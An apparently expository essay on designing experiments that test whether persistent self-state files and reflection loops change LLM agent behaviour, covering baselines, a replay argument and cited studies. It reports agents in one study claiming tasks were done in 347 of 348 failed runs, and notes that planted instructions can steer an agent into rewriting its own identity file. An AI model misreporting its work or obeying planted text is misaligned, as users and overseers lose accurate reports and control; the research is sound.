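# Testing whether persistent self-state and reflection loops change a language model's behaviour

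## What persistent self-state and reflection loops are

A persistent language-model agent is a language model inside software that keeps a written record about the agent and includes it in every call to the model. This record, called the agent's self-state, may hold a name and purpose, an account of earlier work, and rules the model has drawn from its mistakes. Many such agents also run a reflection loop, in which the model periodically reviews what it did and writes down conclusions for use in later calls. Builders tend to describe these agents as assistants that learn and develop a character. An experiment can test the behavioural part of that description by comparing the agent with the same model without the record. Designing the comparison requires knowing fairly exactly what the software does at each step.

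### A model call keeps nothing

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, don't change while this happens, and the model keeps nothing from a request after it ends. OpenAI describes each request to its text-generation service as "independent and stateless". Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* to send the whole conversation every time. A chat product seems to remember earlier messages because its software sends them again with each new one.

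Those earlier messages can include replies the model never wrote. Anthropic lets developers insert such replies for its model, Claude, which continues from them. An experimenter can therefore give a model another agent's history or an invented one.

Both companies now offer to store conversations on their own servers, but the model must still receive the earlier conversation as input, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a stored chain as input. Reasoning models also generate working text before they answer. OpenAI returns this text in encrypted form so that a developer can send it back for use in a later call. In that case, the model receives something the experimenter cannot read.

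In *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can hold something in mind between turns without writing it down. Each trial asked the model to think of a whole number from one to ten and keep it secret, then inserted a fixed reply claiming it had done so. The experimenters then asked whether it was a particular number, 200 times for each of the ten. If a model had picked a number each time and answered honestly, its rates of answering yes for the ten numbers would add up to one. Of 17 models from 2024 and 2025, seven never answered yes. Three had sums close to one, including a version of GPT-4o at 1.085. But that version's sum was 2.18 when it was given three numbers to choose from and zero when it was given thirty, so the good score looks like luck. In another test, the models were asked to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions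 comparing it with other things. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 173.

In the guessing game, Huang and colleagues wrote the opening reply themselves, which weakens the test because the model never had a turn in which to choose a number. A sum of one would not have proved much either, since a model that says yes to every question a tenth of the time would get the same sum without storing a number. The way the calls work is better evidence that models are stateless, and these results are consistent with it. A newer model that carries its encrypted reasoning forward might well pass by writing the number there, where the questioner cannot see it.

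### From stored critiques to editable identity files

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for working around this. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model wrote a critique after attempting a task, and the software stored it for later use. Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compares the stored critiques to a post-mortem journal. Shinn's group reported higher scores on programming problems. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, placed 25 simulated characters in a town. The software logged what each character observed, with a time and an importance score, and the characters repeatedly observed, reflected and planned. Park's group also removed the reflection step to see what changed.

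By 2026 the stored text had turned into files about the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source program, connects a model to messaging apps and gives it a folder of plain text files. One of them, SOUL.md, sets out the agent's personality, boundaries and tone. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes advice to have opinions and be concise, and ends by inviting the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is. A second file, MEMORY.md, holds what the agent saves for the long term. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that the model remembers only what the software saves to disk, and that "there is no hidden state".

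Someone other than the agent can influence what its self-state contains. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an outsider can plant instructions in material that an OpenClaw agent processes, and so steer the agent into editing its own SOUL.md.

### One cycle of a persistent agent

Take an invented agent that maintains the tests of a small weather-data library. Its self-state is a single file:

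```
SELF.md, revision 14

Identity
  I look after the tests of a weather-data library.
  When a specification is unclear I ask before I change code.

Past work
  Episode 11: changed the date parser, broke three tests, reverted.
  Episode 13: asked about time zones. Answer: store everything in UTC.

Lessons
  Run all the tests before reporting success, not only the new one.
```

A task comes in: the rainfall test fails on the data for March. The software loads the file and builds the assembled prompt, which is the complete input to the model for one call:

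```
INSTRUCTIONS
  You can read and edit files and run commands in this folder.
  The project context below comes from earlier sessions.

PROJECT CONTEXT
  (the text of SELF.md, revision 14, word for word)

TASK
  The rainfall test fails on the March data.
  Find the cause and repair it.
```

The model opens the March data, finds that the weather station records missing rainfall as -99, leaves those entries out of the average and runs all the tests, which pass. In the reflection call that follows, the model receives the self-state, the session log and the test results, with an instruction to write down whatever will matter later. It adds the lesson that missing rainfall appears as -99 and should be filtered out before averaging. The software saves the file as revision 15, and the next task starts from that revision.

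Working systems vary at every one of these steps. Loading is the easiest one to misunderstand in one's own agent. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a Northeastern University group that runs several of them, the model opens SOUL.md and MEMORY.md itself as its first action, because another file instructs it to. OpenClaw's *System prompt* states that, as of May 2026, the software inserts both files on every turn. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* states that by August it inserted them on the first turn of a new session. Changes between versions may explain some of these differences. Under the arrangement that the Bau Lab describes, a model can fail to open the file, and the run then tests an agent without a self-state. The May version of OpenClaw also cuts any file at 12,000 characters by default and all of them together at 60,000, so a self-state that grows past the limit loses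 text from the prompt without anyone having edited it.

Systems differ in what triggers reflection. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a simulation built to measure how agents revise their identities, the model scores each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and reflection begins when the running total passes a threshold. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the source code of agents including Letta Code, which can start reflection after a set number of steps or when the software compresses the conversation. OpenClaw has a background process that moves short-term material into MEMORY.md, but it is off unless the owner turns it on. If a paper reports only that it tested "an OpenClaw agent", readers therefore can't tell whether this process ran.

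A system can record everything or select what to keep. The soul.py system in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) automatically appends every exchange to a log, so its state persists without any reflection. Systems that have the model rewrite or summarise its record lose some of it each time. Du calls this summarisation drift and notes that rare details are lost first, however important they are. OpenClaw saves the previous version of MEMORY.md before its background process rewrites it, so an experimenter can recover what the file contained before a given change.

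### The cycle in notation

Let t number the episodes, an episode being one task from start to finish. Write u(t) for the task, s(t) for the self-state at its start, a(t) for what the agent does, and f(t) for the feedback, such as test results or a user's complaint. Then

a(t) ~ π( · | u(t), s(t) )

s(t+1) = M( s(t), u(t), f(t), a(t) )

The first line means that the action is a random draw from a probability distribution π, which depends on the task and the self-state. In the second line, M is the update rule, which covers whatever the software and the reflection step do to turn the old self-state into the new one. Du writes the loop in nearly the same form. Another survey, *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes everything in the store from the part that the software retrieves for the present step, which is the only part that can affect what the model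 does.

The software computes the assembled prompt, p(t), from u(t) and s(t), and the model receives nothing else, so the first line amounts to a(t) ~ π( · | p(t) ). Two agents that run the same model in identical working folders, with assembled prompts that match word for word, therefore have the same probability of every action, however different their pasts. If someone typed revision 15 by hand and gave it to a model that had never processed a weather file, that model would be exactly as likely to filter out the -99s as the agent that found them. Any difference between the two would be sampling noise, the variation between repeated runs on the same prompt. An agent's past can strongly affect what it does, but only by leaving something that the next call takes in.

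M usually contains a model call, so it is random too. Two copies of the agent started from revision 14 and given the same tasks in the same order will write different lessons. Those lessons change what each copy does, which changes the lessons it writes next. Du observes that a single bad entry can contaminate the store for many steps. One agent's episodes are therefore not independent of each other. The independent unit is the agent history, which is everything one agent has done and written since it was started.

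### When state is not prompt text

The argument from identical prompts fails for two kinds of system. In the first, the developer keeps training the model on the agent's own episodes, so the weights change and π shifts with t. The same prompt can then produce different behaviour in March and in June, and nobody can find the cause by comparing texts.

Stored latent memory keeps the model's weights fixed and saves arrays of numbers from inside the model instead of text. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, added small trainable components to Flan-T5-XL, a model of about three billion parameters. If Z(t) is the model's internal encoding of the current turn, the memory array P follows the rule P(t) = Write(P(t-1), Z(t)), and the part of the model that generates text uses both Z(t) and the old array, P(t-1). After training, the array kept filling during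 ordinary use. Jeong compared six designs on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations. All six recalled something from earlier sessions with the larger of two memory sizes, but three collapsed with the smaller one. This pilot used one model and one dataset, so it shows little more than feasibility. To give one agent another's state, an experimenter would have to copy an array that, unlike text, nobody can proofread.

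OpenAI's encrypted reasoning is a mixed case because it passes through the prompt but can't be inspected. People mostly build and study agents that keep their state as plain text.

### Parts that experiments bundle together

"Persistent self-state" in a paper's title often refers to several separable things. If a comparison turns them all on at once, we can't tell which of them caused any change in the model's behaviour.

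The identity description sets out who the agent is and how it behaves. In the weather agent, it is the two lines under Identity. Much of this text doesn't come from the agent's experience. OpenClaw's template, for example, already contains a lot of behavioural advice when it is installed. A change in behaviour that appears as soon as the file is added is therefore an effect of the starting text, s(0), not of the agent's history. *MicroVerse* separates the starting text from later changes by storing a fixed initial profile beside an editable current one. Each profile contains values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and only reflection can change the current one.

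Episodic memory is the record of particular events. Luo and colleagues use the word "storage" only for records that match what happened entry by entry. Lessons are generalisations from such records. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on three separate days, and the agent's record might shrink to the single fact that the user prefers day before month. A lesson can be useful without being about the agent. The line about -99 would help any model working on the rainfall data, so an improvement from it is evidence that the information is useful, but little evidence about identity. The general-purpose agent in *Synergy* (2026) keeps task experience in a separate layer from its other memories, which it files under eight types, including "self".

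The reflection step is a process rather than a text. It requires at least one additional model call and gives the model a second look at its work. An agent can have a self-state without a reflection step, as soul.py does, and it could also run the reflection call and discard the output.

With scheduled activity, the software also calls the model when no user has asked for anything. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default check every 30 minutes that continues the agent's main conversation. These calls give the agent more chances to revise its files. An agent with this schedule makes over 300 more calls a week than one without it, so a difference in their behaviour might come from the extra computation alone.

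Finally, an agent's software can persist alongside its self-description and memory. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) splits the persistent part of an agent into identity, memory and an executable body, which consists of code, prompts and tools. The agents at the Bau Lab installed an email bridge and wrote a startup script to repair their browser after restarts. Such software changes what an agent can do even if someone later deletes everything it has written about itself. An experiment that lets agents install software therefore has to give the comparison agent the same folder or reset the folder for both.

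### What "stateless baseline" can mean

Authors use "stateless" to describe both models and agents. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, distinguish an agent that only calls a model repeatedly, with no accumulated context, from one whose prompts include earlier exchanges or a summary of them. The underlying model is stateless in both cases, and how persistent the second agent appears depends on how someone selects and trims the text in its prompts. Calling a baseline "stateless" therefore does not specify what it receives, and at least three versions are possible.

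| Baseline | What the model receives | What a comparison with the full agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| No history at all | The current message or step only | Does any record of the past help? |
| History within one episode | Everything since the present task began | Does carrying material from one task to the next change behaviour? |
| Full transcript, no self-description | The raw record of all earlier episodes | Does a selected, rewritten self-state do more than the record it came from? |

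The first baseline, with no history, is nearly always too weak. The weather agent would have no record of which file it had opened a minute before. If it lost to the persistent agent, that would show only that tasks with several steps require a record of the earlier ones. Jeong's experiment uses a baseline like this, which receives only the current turn and is then asked about facts from earlier turns, so it scores exactly zero by construction. That is a reasonable zero point for measuring recall, but the baseline is too weak to be a useful comparison for a persistent agent.

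The middle version is the sensible default for the "stateless baseline". It uses the same model and tools but carries nothing over from earlier episodes. A comparison with it isolates the effect of persistence between tasks, but still tests identity, memories and lessons together rather than separately.

Giving the baseline the full transcript makes the test harder, because both agents then have access to the same past. But the transcript is also longer than the self-state. Du notes that models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end, so an agent with a short self-state might do better just because it has less to read. The transcript can also give the baseline a self-description. If an agent has introduced itself as careful for twenty episodes, the transcript includes those introductions.

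The method used to remove the identity file, SOUL.md, affects the baseline prompt. Deleting the file makes OpenClaw add a line reporting it missing, so the prompt still mentions an absent identity. Leaving the file blank keeps any mention of identity out of the prompt, because OpenClaw skips blank files.

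## Which claim is being tested, and what result would support it

Besides choosing a baseline, the experimenter has to decide what a difference from it would mean. People who report that persistent state changed an agent's behaviour may mean that the agent acts differently from the plain model, that its own past shaped its behaviour, or that it does better work. Each claim needs its own experiment. But no experiment on an ordinary text-based agent can show that the agent's past affects it other than through the text in its prompt.

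### The replay argument

As the equations for the agent's cycle showed, a persistent agent and a fresh copy of its model are equally likely to give any particular reply when they receive the same assembled prompt. This replay argument assumes that the weights are frozen and that all of the agent's state enters the prompt as text. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that learns by rewriting a library of instructions and code, states the same premise, that with fixed weights "all adaptation must come from the input".

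Let h(t) be everything that happened to the agent before episode t. Then, in the notation used earlier,

P( a(t) | p(t), h(t) ) = π( a(t) | p(t) )

The agent's past affects its action only through the prompt. A reply in which the weather agent mentions the three tests it broke in episode 11 is therefore not evidence of an effect beyond the prompt. Collecting a thousand replies to that prompt would not provide such evidence either, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same distribution.

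The loop does its work earlier, by determining which text reaches the prompt. Across many episodes, the probability of an action in one arm (one of the conditions in the comparison) is a sum over all the prompts that could occur:

P( a | arm ) = Σ P( p | arm ) × π( a | p )

The factor π is the same in every arm, so any difference between arms comes from P( p | arm ). Suppose reflection leads the weather agent to write a warning about shared code in six histories out of ten. The model asks before editing shared code 50% of the time with the warning in its prompt and 20% of the time without it. The persistent arm then asks at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, compared with 0.20 for the baseline. The loop caused this 18-point gap entirely by changing the text in the prompt. Typing the warning into every prompt by hand would raise the rate to 0.50.

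*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) correctly argues that an agent's identity has no dedicated place in the system and that each call rebuilds it from whatever text is in the context. This comes close to the view, which a sceptic could adopt, that persistence is just a roundabout way of writing prompts. But nobody chose the weather agent's lessons in advance. Whether a model that writes part of its own prompt for forty episodes ends up with something useful, harmful or irrelevant is an empirical question that the replay argument doesn't settle.

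### Where the premises can fail

Tools cause the most common difficulty, because an episode usually takes many calls and the agent can open files between them. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026), for example, a coding assistant controlled a body on a simulated island and kept its memories in a folder of text files. Two such agents with the same opening prompt but different folders will diverge as soon as one of them reads a file. The argument still holds for each call, because the contents of that file are included in the next prompt. It holds for the whole episode only if the experimenter also matches everything the tools can access.

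Retrieval adds a similar complication. In *Memento-Skills*, a separate component picks one stored item c from the memory m with probability μ, and the frozen model then acts on that item:

P( a | u, m ) = Σ μ( c | u, m ) × π( a | u, c )

The developers train this component to pick items that lead to success, so an agent of this kind could change its behaviour even if the language model and every stored file stayed the same. An experimenter comparing two such agents has to match the text they retrieve as well as their memory stores.

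Software can also drop text that the experimenter believes is present. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reconstructs an incident with an agent called Paul, which ran on a customised version of OpenClaw. The software supplied Paul's persona text only on the turn that created the session. Later turns omitted it but kept the earlier conversation, in which Paul had spoken in that persona. Anyone who checked the persona file on disk would have thought the model was still receiving it.

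The argument doesn't hold if the model's weights are updated, because an update changes π. But the experimenter can then easily test for an effect beyond the prompt by sending the model the same prompt before and after the update.

Latent memory does not meet the requirement that state be text. In *ScopeMem* (2026), a small trained module writes 16 vectors and places them before the input to a frozen model that operates graphical interfaces. The results suggest that "memory" may be the wrong word for such vectors. The experimenters withheld the interaction history from the module but left it in the frozen model's context. If the vectors had helped by recording the past, most of the gain should have disappeared, but it did not. With the usual training, the module behaved as though it was revising decisions, and it changed correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

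Finally, the company serving the model may update it, which can shift its behaviour between one batch of runs and the next. Hosted models can also return different outputs for the same input. The study of Paul used a single dated version of Claude Opus 4.5 throughout. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tied each model to one provider and set the run to stop if a response reported a different one. If a persistent agent and a fresh copy still behave differently on what looks like the same prompt, this kind of mismatch is a more likely explanation than a hidden influence of the agent's past.

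### Five claims

An experiment can support the five remaining claims. The contrasts below use probes, which are fixed test situations given to every arm. The agent stores nothing from the probes.

| Claim | What to compare | Prediction | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | The persistent agent and the stateless baseline | Their actions differ by more than two runs of the same arm do | The gap is no wider than the gap between two baseline runs |
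| Content | The agent's self-state and a text of the same length and format with different content | Behaviour follows the content | An irrelevant text produces the same change |
| History | A state from the agent's own past and an equally good state from elsewhere | The agent acts differently with its own | Both states produce the same behaviour |
| Loop | An agent that keeps rewriting its state and one whose state stays fixed | The gap between them changes as episodes accumulate | The agent with the fixed state behaves the same way throughout |
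| Benefit | The persistent agent and the baseline, scored on the task | The score rises at comparable cost | Behaviour changes, but the score stays level or falls |

The claims become more demanding down the table, but not every claim implies the ones above it. The content claim implies the difference claim, and the history claim implies the content claim. The benefit claim requires neither history nor a loop, since a good file that someone else wrote once could help an agent.

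To show that memory changes a model's behaviour, a test must find a difference larger than sampling noise, which can be very large. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a model choose moves in 1,756 fixed positions from Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. When the model was run twice with an empty memory, it chose a different move in 46.7% of positions. With stored reflections from earlier games, its moves differed from the first empty-memory run in 59.8% to 78.2% of positions, depending on the set of reflections. The memory did have an effect, but a single comparison of runs with and without it would have attributed the whole difference to memory, even though most of the difference was noise in the weakest case.

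Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, correct for this by calling the model twice in each arm. Write D(A,B) for the share of decisions that differ between a call in arm A and a call in arm B, and D(A,A) for the share that differ between two calls in arm A. Their measure is

T = D(A,B) − ½ [ D(A,A) + D(B,B) ]

If the calls are independent, the expected value of T for one decision is half the sum, over all possible actions, of the squared difference between the two arms' probabilities. This expected value is zero only when the arms have the same distribution. Because the differences are squared, a modest effect produces a small T. The weather agent's rise from 0.20 to 0.38 in the earlier example gives a T of about 0.03. When an experimenter knows which action to expect more of, the difference in its rate between the two arms is easier to interpret than T.

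To test whether the content of the text affects the model's behaviour, the experimenter changes the text and leaves everything else alone. In *ReplayLens*, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a log of 24 earlier trials with their scores and asked it to choose among four ways of sampling data. Swapping which scores belonged to which actions gave a T of 0.807, where 1 would mean that every decision changed. Moving intact records to new positions gave a T of zero. The model's choices depended on the recorded results, not on their position in the list.

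*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies the same logic to robots. The experimenters created two different pasts, let each update the robot's memory in the normal way, and then brought both to the same present, verifying that even the camera images and clocks matched. They queried the control policy once with each memory, so any difference in the action came from the memory. They also evaluated each action in both possible worlds, because a memory can change what a robot does without making the action fit what happened.

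According to the replay argument, an agent's own history can matter only by producing text that other sources would not have produced. That text might contain details of the project or correct mistakes the model tends to make. One way to test for this is a swapped-state control, in which one arm receives a self-state from a different agent of the same kind, matched in length and format. Making the two states equally good is difficult. If the agent's own file is simply more accurate or more relevant to the task, the comparison measures that difference in quality.

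In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested agents using a calendar, a task list or a mail client whose interface then changed without any error message. Agents that had completed a task under the old interface tended to copy their old call, which no longer worked. When the researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a brief step that checked the result, most of this harm went away, because the agents copied the check too. The check step explains the difference better than whether the history was real or invented. Deleting that step from the invented history, or adding it to the real one, would test this explanation.

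*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) swapped the memory stores and conversation histories of two agents in a simulated society but left their persona prompts in place. Over the next 24 hours, each agent behaved like the one whose memories it had received. For comparison, unchanged copies of both agents also ran for 24 hours from the same point. In all 88 turns, a swapped agent's description of what it was about to do was closer in wording to those from the unchanged copy of the other agent than to those from its own unchanged copy. This is good evidence that content matters, though it comes from a single pair of agents. It doesn't support the history claim, because the two states differed in nearly everything. If anything, it shows how readily an agent acts on a past that isn't its own.

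The loop shows its effect over time, so a test of it needs to compare the agent with one whose state was fixed earlier, either at the start or after the first few episodes, and then run both through further episodes. Giving a fresh agent the weather agent's file after forty episodes and comparing the two on a probe would not test the loop, because by the replay argument they must behave alike.

The agents being compared will not meet the same situations, because their actions affect what happens next. An agent that asks more questions receives more answers, and those answers feed its next reflection. *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) separates this effect from the direct effect of the text in the agents' prompts by running each comparison twice. In the live version, each agent's actions determine what it meets next. In the replayed version, both agents receive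 the same recorded sequence of situations and retrieve the same memories. If the agents behave differently in the live version but not in the replay, the difference arose because their own actions led them into different situations. This is still a genuine effect of the loop, and a test that used only fixed probes would miss it.

A live loop is a poor setting for testing whether the content of a self-state affects behaviour. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) describes discussions among agents whose identity labels the researchers varied. They deliberately made the agents stateless because, in a conversation with memory, a change in behaviour could have come from any earlier turn.

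A claim that persistent state improves performance should name the model and the task, and say whether the environment stayed the same between the experience and the test, because the same sort of state can help or harm depending on these conditions. *Experience Rot* tested agents with documentation that left out what certain values meant. Agents with no earlier task succeeded 63% of the time, those with experience of the current interface succeeded every time, and those with experience of the old interface succeeded 23% of the time. *REM* (2026) tested one memory design for coding agents on five models. The three weaker models solved 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points more problems with a document drawn from past experience. The two strongest solved fewer under every memory condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Each model had only one run, so the pattern of gains and losses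 is more trustworthy than any single figure.

### Sorting observations by claim

Builders often point to kept commitments as a sign that persistence works. The weather agent's user told it in episode 13 to store all times in UTC, and in episode 30 it still does. This supports the difference claim if the baseline stores times in another time zone, and the content claim if the habit stops when someone removes the entry containing the instruction. The result is weak on its own because the instruction is in the prompt, and the model already follows instructions.

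An agent may also keep to its goal because of the software around the model. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested whether agents persist towards a numerical target, adding parts of a controller one at a time on 36 tasks. Filtering out duplicate submissions didn't raise the success rate above that of a checker alone. Adding a memory of pages already searched brought it to 44.4%. The full controller, which also held a buffer of documents the agent had seen and could still submit, reached 72.2%. Much of the gain came from that buffer, but an observer watching the agent could easily credit its memory in general.

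A fall in repeated errors is evidence of benefit only when compared with a plain retry, which is another attempt from the same starting point with no text from the failed one, because models sometimes succeed that way too. The errors also have to be the ones that matter. With stored reflections, Ban and colleagues' Gomoku player chose an acceptable move in 9.2% to 10.3% of positions, up from 8.0%, because it made fewer illegal moves. The share of acceptable moves among its legal ones did not rise in any of twelve comparisons, so the reflections helped it follow the rules but did not improve its choice among legal moves. Ban and colleagues count this as a failure in their five-part test of capability.

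Transfer to new situations is stronger evidence for content and benefit, because the stored text cannot simply contain the answer. Cloos and colleagues left 13 agents on their island for thirty hours without a task, then gave them four goals that nobody had mentioned before. They compared these agents with 13 others whose memory files held only the starting template. When the goal was to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and the new ones 3.5. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

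The group comparison shows that the files helped on some goals. To find out which parts helped, Cloos and colleagues erased individual entries. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra blocks. Without that note, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals did not change. Another agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that entry. Each agent had five runs per goal, and the researchers chose which agents to edit, so the experiment shows that single entries can affect performance but not how often they do. The experiment also tested transfer to new goals in a familiar world, and some of the notes might have been useless on a different island.

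Whether the order of events affects an agent's behaviour is relevant to the loop claim, because a system that just added up its records would reach the same state in any order. But order can matter without reflection. In *ReplayLens*, Xu and colleagues tested a memory with 16 slots that discarded the oldest entry when full. Loading the same events in a different order changed the agent's later decisions, with a T of 0.570, compared with 0.003 for a memory that averaged similar records. The decisions changed because the agent had lost different records, not because it had developed a view of its past. Reordering also made its decisions only slightly worse, with average scores of 0.668 and 0.673, so order can strongly affect an agent's decisions while barely affecting their quality.

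Hysteresis, a behavioural change that remains after its cause is reversed, can occur even if the replay argument is correct. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent ran for a while under an edited self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers. The author then restored the original description but kept the accumulated memory, and the agent's behaviour did not return to the baseline. The prompt still contained text from the edited period, so a lasting effect is expected under the replay argument. Such a result supports the claim about content, and may also support the claim about the loop if the agent wrote the remaining text itself. An experimenter who restores all the stored text and still finds a lasting change should look for a failed premise, such as a file the agent can open or an update to the model.

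An agent's self-description can match its behaviour for two reasons. The line "I ask before I change code" may cause the weather agent to ask. Or the model may often ask by default, and have written the line after noticing this during reflection. In the second case, the baseline asks just as often and the file changes nothing. *On the functional self of LLMs*, an essay proposing research on whether models have lasting characters, distinguishes such built-in tendencies from the personas that a prompt can impose. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by replacing the line with its opposite. If the agent keeps asking just as often, the original description was accurate but had no detectable effect on its behaviour.

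### Signs that support none of the five

A language model can talk fluently about its continuity without having any. For *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), researchers gave a language model a data profile of each agent in a simulation and asked it to speak as that agent. The profile held a few scores, the group averages and a list of when the agent's behaviour had switched. One reply describes having changed twice, with reflection reinforcing a tendency to withdraw only from around step 508. The model had been through none of those steps. An agent's remarks about its past show at most that its prompt contained some record of a past, and a stateless model can invent a past on request. Measuring how much agents talk about their past doesn't solve this problem, because an agent with a biography in its prompt will mention its past more than an agent without one.

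Another problem with a reflective tone is that the software prompts the model for it. A reflection call instructs the model to review its work and draw conclusions, and the model will usually do so even when there is nothing to conclude. The layout of a prompt can also suggest a particular conclusion. *MicroVerse* notes that showing an agent its initial profile beside its current one may imply that the agent should have changed.

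An agent's confident references to past experience don't show that the experience is useful. The agents in *Experience Rot* mentioned the earlier task as often when it was out of date as when it was still valid. One explained that it could search the documentation but already knew the format. When complete documentation was available, the agent reported the task as done at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs. Xu and colleagues could detect the failures only because a program checked what the calendar and the other services had stored.

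Growing files show only that the software can write to disk. Cloos and colleagues' agents added to their memories at a roughly steady rate for thirty hours and rarely deleted anything. But one agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it never got onto one during those hours or in the later tests. A long file may also be left out of the prompt, or be included without affecting the model's behaviour.

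These signs cannot establish even the weakest claim because none of them involves a comparison. They may still be worth recording, since a strange remark in a reflection can suggest what to test next.

### An agent that becomes cautious after a mistake

In episode 11, the weather agent broke three tests by changing the date parser. Suppose it then writes the lesson "Ask before changing code that other modules use" and seems to ask more often from then on. The rates below are invented to show what each comparison could establish.

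To test the difference claim, the experimenter gives the same ambiguous request about shared code to many copies of the persistent agent and of the stateless baseline. The persistent agents ask before acting in 60% of runs and the baseline in 35%. Two separate batches of baseline runs differ by only 4 points, so the 25-point gap supports a difference. If the baseline had asked in 58% of runs, the observer who thought the agent had become cautious would probably have been seeing the model's ordinary behaviour.

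To test whether the lesson's content matters, the experimenter replaces the lesson with an equally long note about disk space. If the rate of asking drops back to 35%, the lesson was responsible. If it stays at 60%, the agent may be reacting to the presence of any record, or to the account of the broken tests elsewhere in its file. A notice-only control, which tells the agent that an earlier attempt failed but gives no record or lesson, would help separate these two explanations.

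*Lessons from Luck* reports an experiment on almost exactly this point. Nakayashiki built 256 small worlds, each with a recurring job and two tools for doing it. One tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of past runs and the other in 50% to 70%. In the relevant runs, a scripted agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. That session had the full log of past runs, a report of the latest failure, and one memory item.

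The 11 models together chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson from the failure, and 0.4% of the time with either an irrelevant note or a lesson that the same model had written after a success. These results support both the difference claim and the content claim. All of these sessions contained the report of a failure, so that report alone had almost no effect. The lesson alone also had almost no effect, since models given the lesson from the failure chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases when the prompt reported that the last run had succeeded. To allow for both, Nakayashiki measured how much more the choice depended on the reported outcome when the model had a matching lesson than when it had the irrelevant note, and found a gap of 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6).

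The average combines models with different results. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, showed the effect, and the largest estimate was 35.2 points. For the other five, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, the analysis ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. Nakayashiki calls these readings exploratory. An experimenter who tested caution on only one model could have reached either conclusion, depending on the model.

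Testing the history claim requires a comparison that Nakayashiki did not make. The experimenter would give the weather agent a lesson written by another agent that had broken shared code in a different library. "Ask before changing code that other modules use" would read much the same whichever agent wrote it, so the result would probably be the same 60%, and the history claim would fail. The claim would have a better chance if the weather agent's own file recorded that the date parser also feeds the rainfall module, and the probe depended on that fact. Even then, the proper comparison is with a file by someone else that includes the same fact.

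To test the loop, the experimenter has one group of agents stop revising its file after episode 11 while another group continues. Suppose both groups ask in 60% of probe runs at first, and by episode 30 the first group is still at 60% while the second has reached 85%. The continued rewriting then had an effect that the fixed lesson did not. This may happen because the agents ask, the tasks go well, and each reflection records that asking worked. An agent that always asks never learns which questions were unnecessary, so its caution can grow without any new mistake to justify it. Or the loop could refine the lesson, so that the agent stops asking about spelling corrections but still asks about the parser. The rate on a single probe can't distinguish these explanations, so the experimenter would need at least one probe where asking is pointless. Each group also needs many separate agent histories,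 since one agent's episodes are not independent.

More caution isn't always better, so the experimenter has to decide beforehand how many broken tests justify one interruption of the user, and then score both. In Nakayashiki's worlds, the cautious response was usually wrong, because the log already showed which tool was better and a single failure didn't change that. How wrong it was depended on the information the model had. The effect was only 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the record described failures as independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, but there a failure could reasonably be taken as a sign that the tool had developed a fault. When Nakayashiki added three sentences to the instruction for writing lessons, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known before the outcome, the rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

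## How prompt text can imitate an effect, and the control for each case

The weather agent's file makes the prompt longer, occupies a privileged place in it, and contains advice and facts about the project. Any of these could make the model ask more questions than a stateless baseline does, whether or not the agent learned anything from its own past.

Whether one of these causes is a confound depends on the claim. None of them undermines a claim only that the agent behaves differently with the file. But an experimenter who claims that the agent's history made it careful has to rule them out, usually by adding an arm that shares only the suspected property with the self-state. Reflection loops also give the agent extra attempts and information about earlier failures, and ruling those out requires changing the procedure, not just the text.

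### Added length

Lengthening a prompt can make a model less accurate even when the added text contains no useful information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took problems that models could already solve and inserted filler between the information and the question. In their strictest test, they stopped the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question grew. With 3,750 filler tokens, the accuracy of two small open models fell by 1.7% to 11.3%, depending on the task. With 30,000, it fell by 7.9% to 50%. Larger commercial models were less affected when the filler was blank space. With 7,500 blank tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 7%, while Gemini 2.0's rose.

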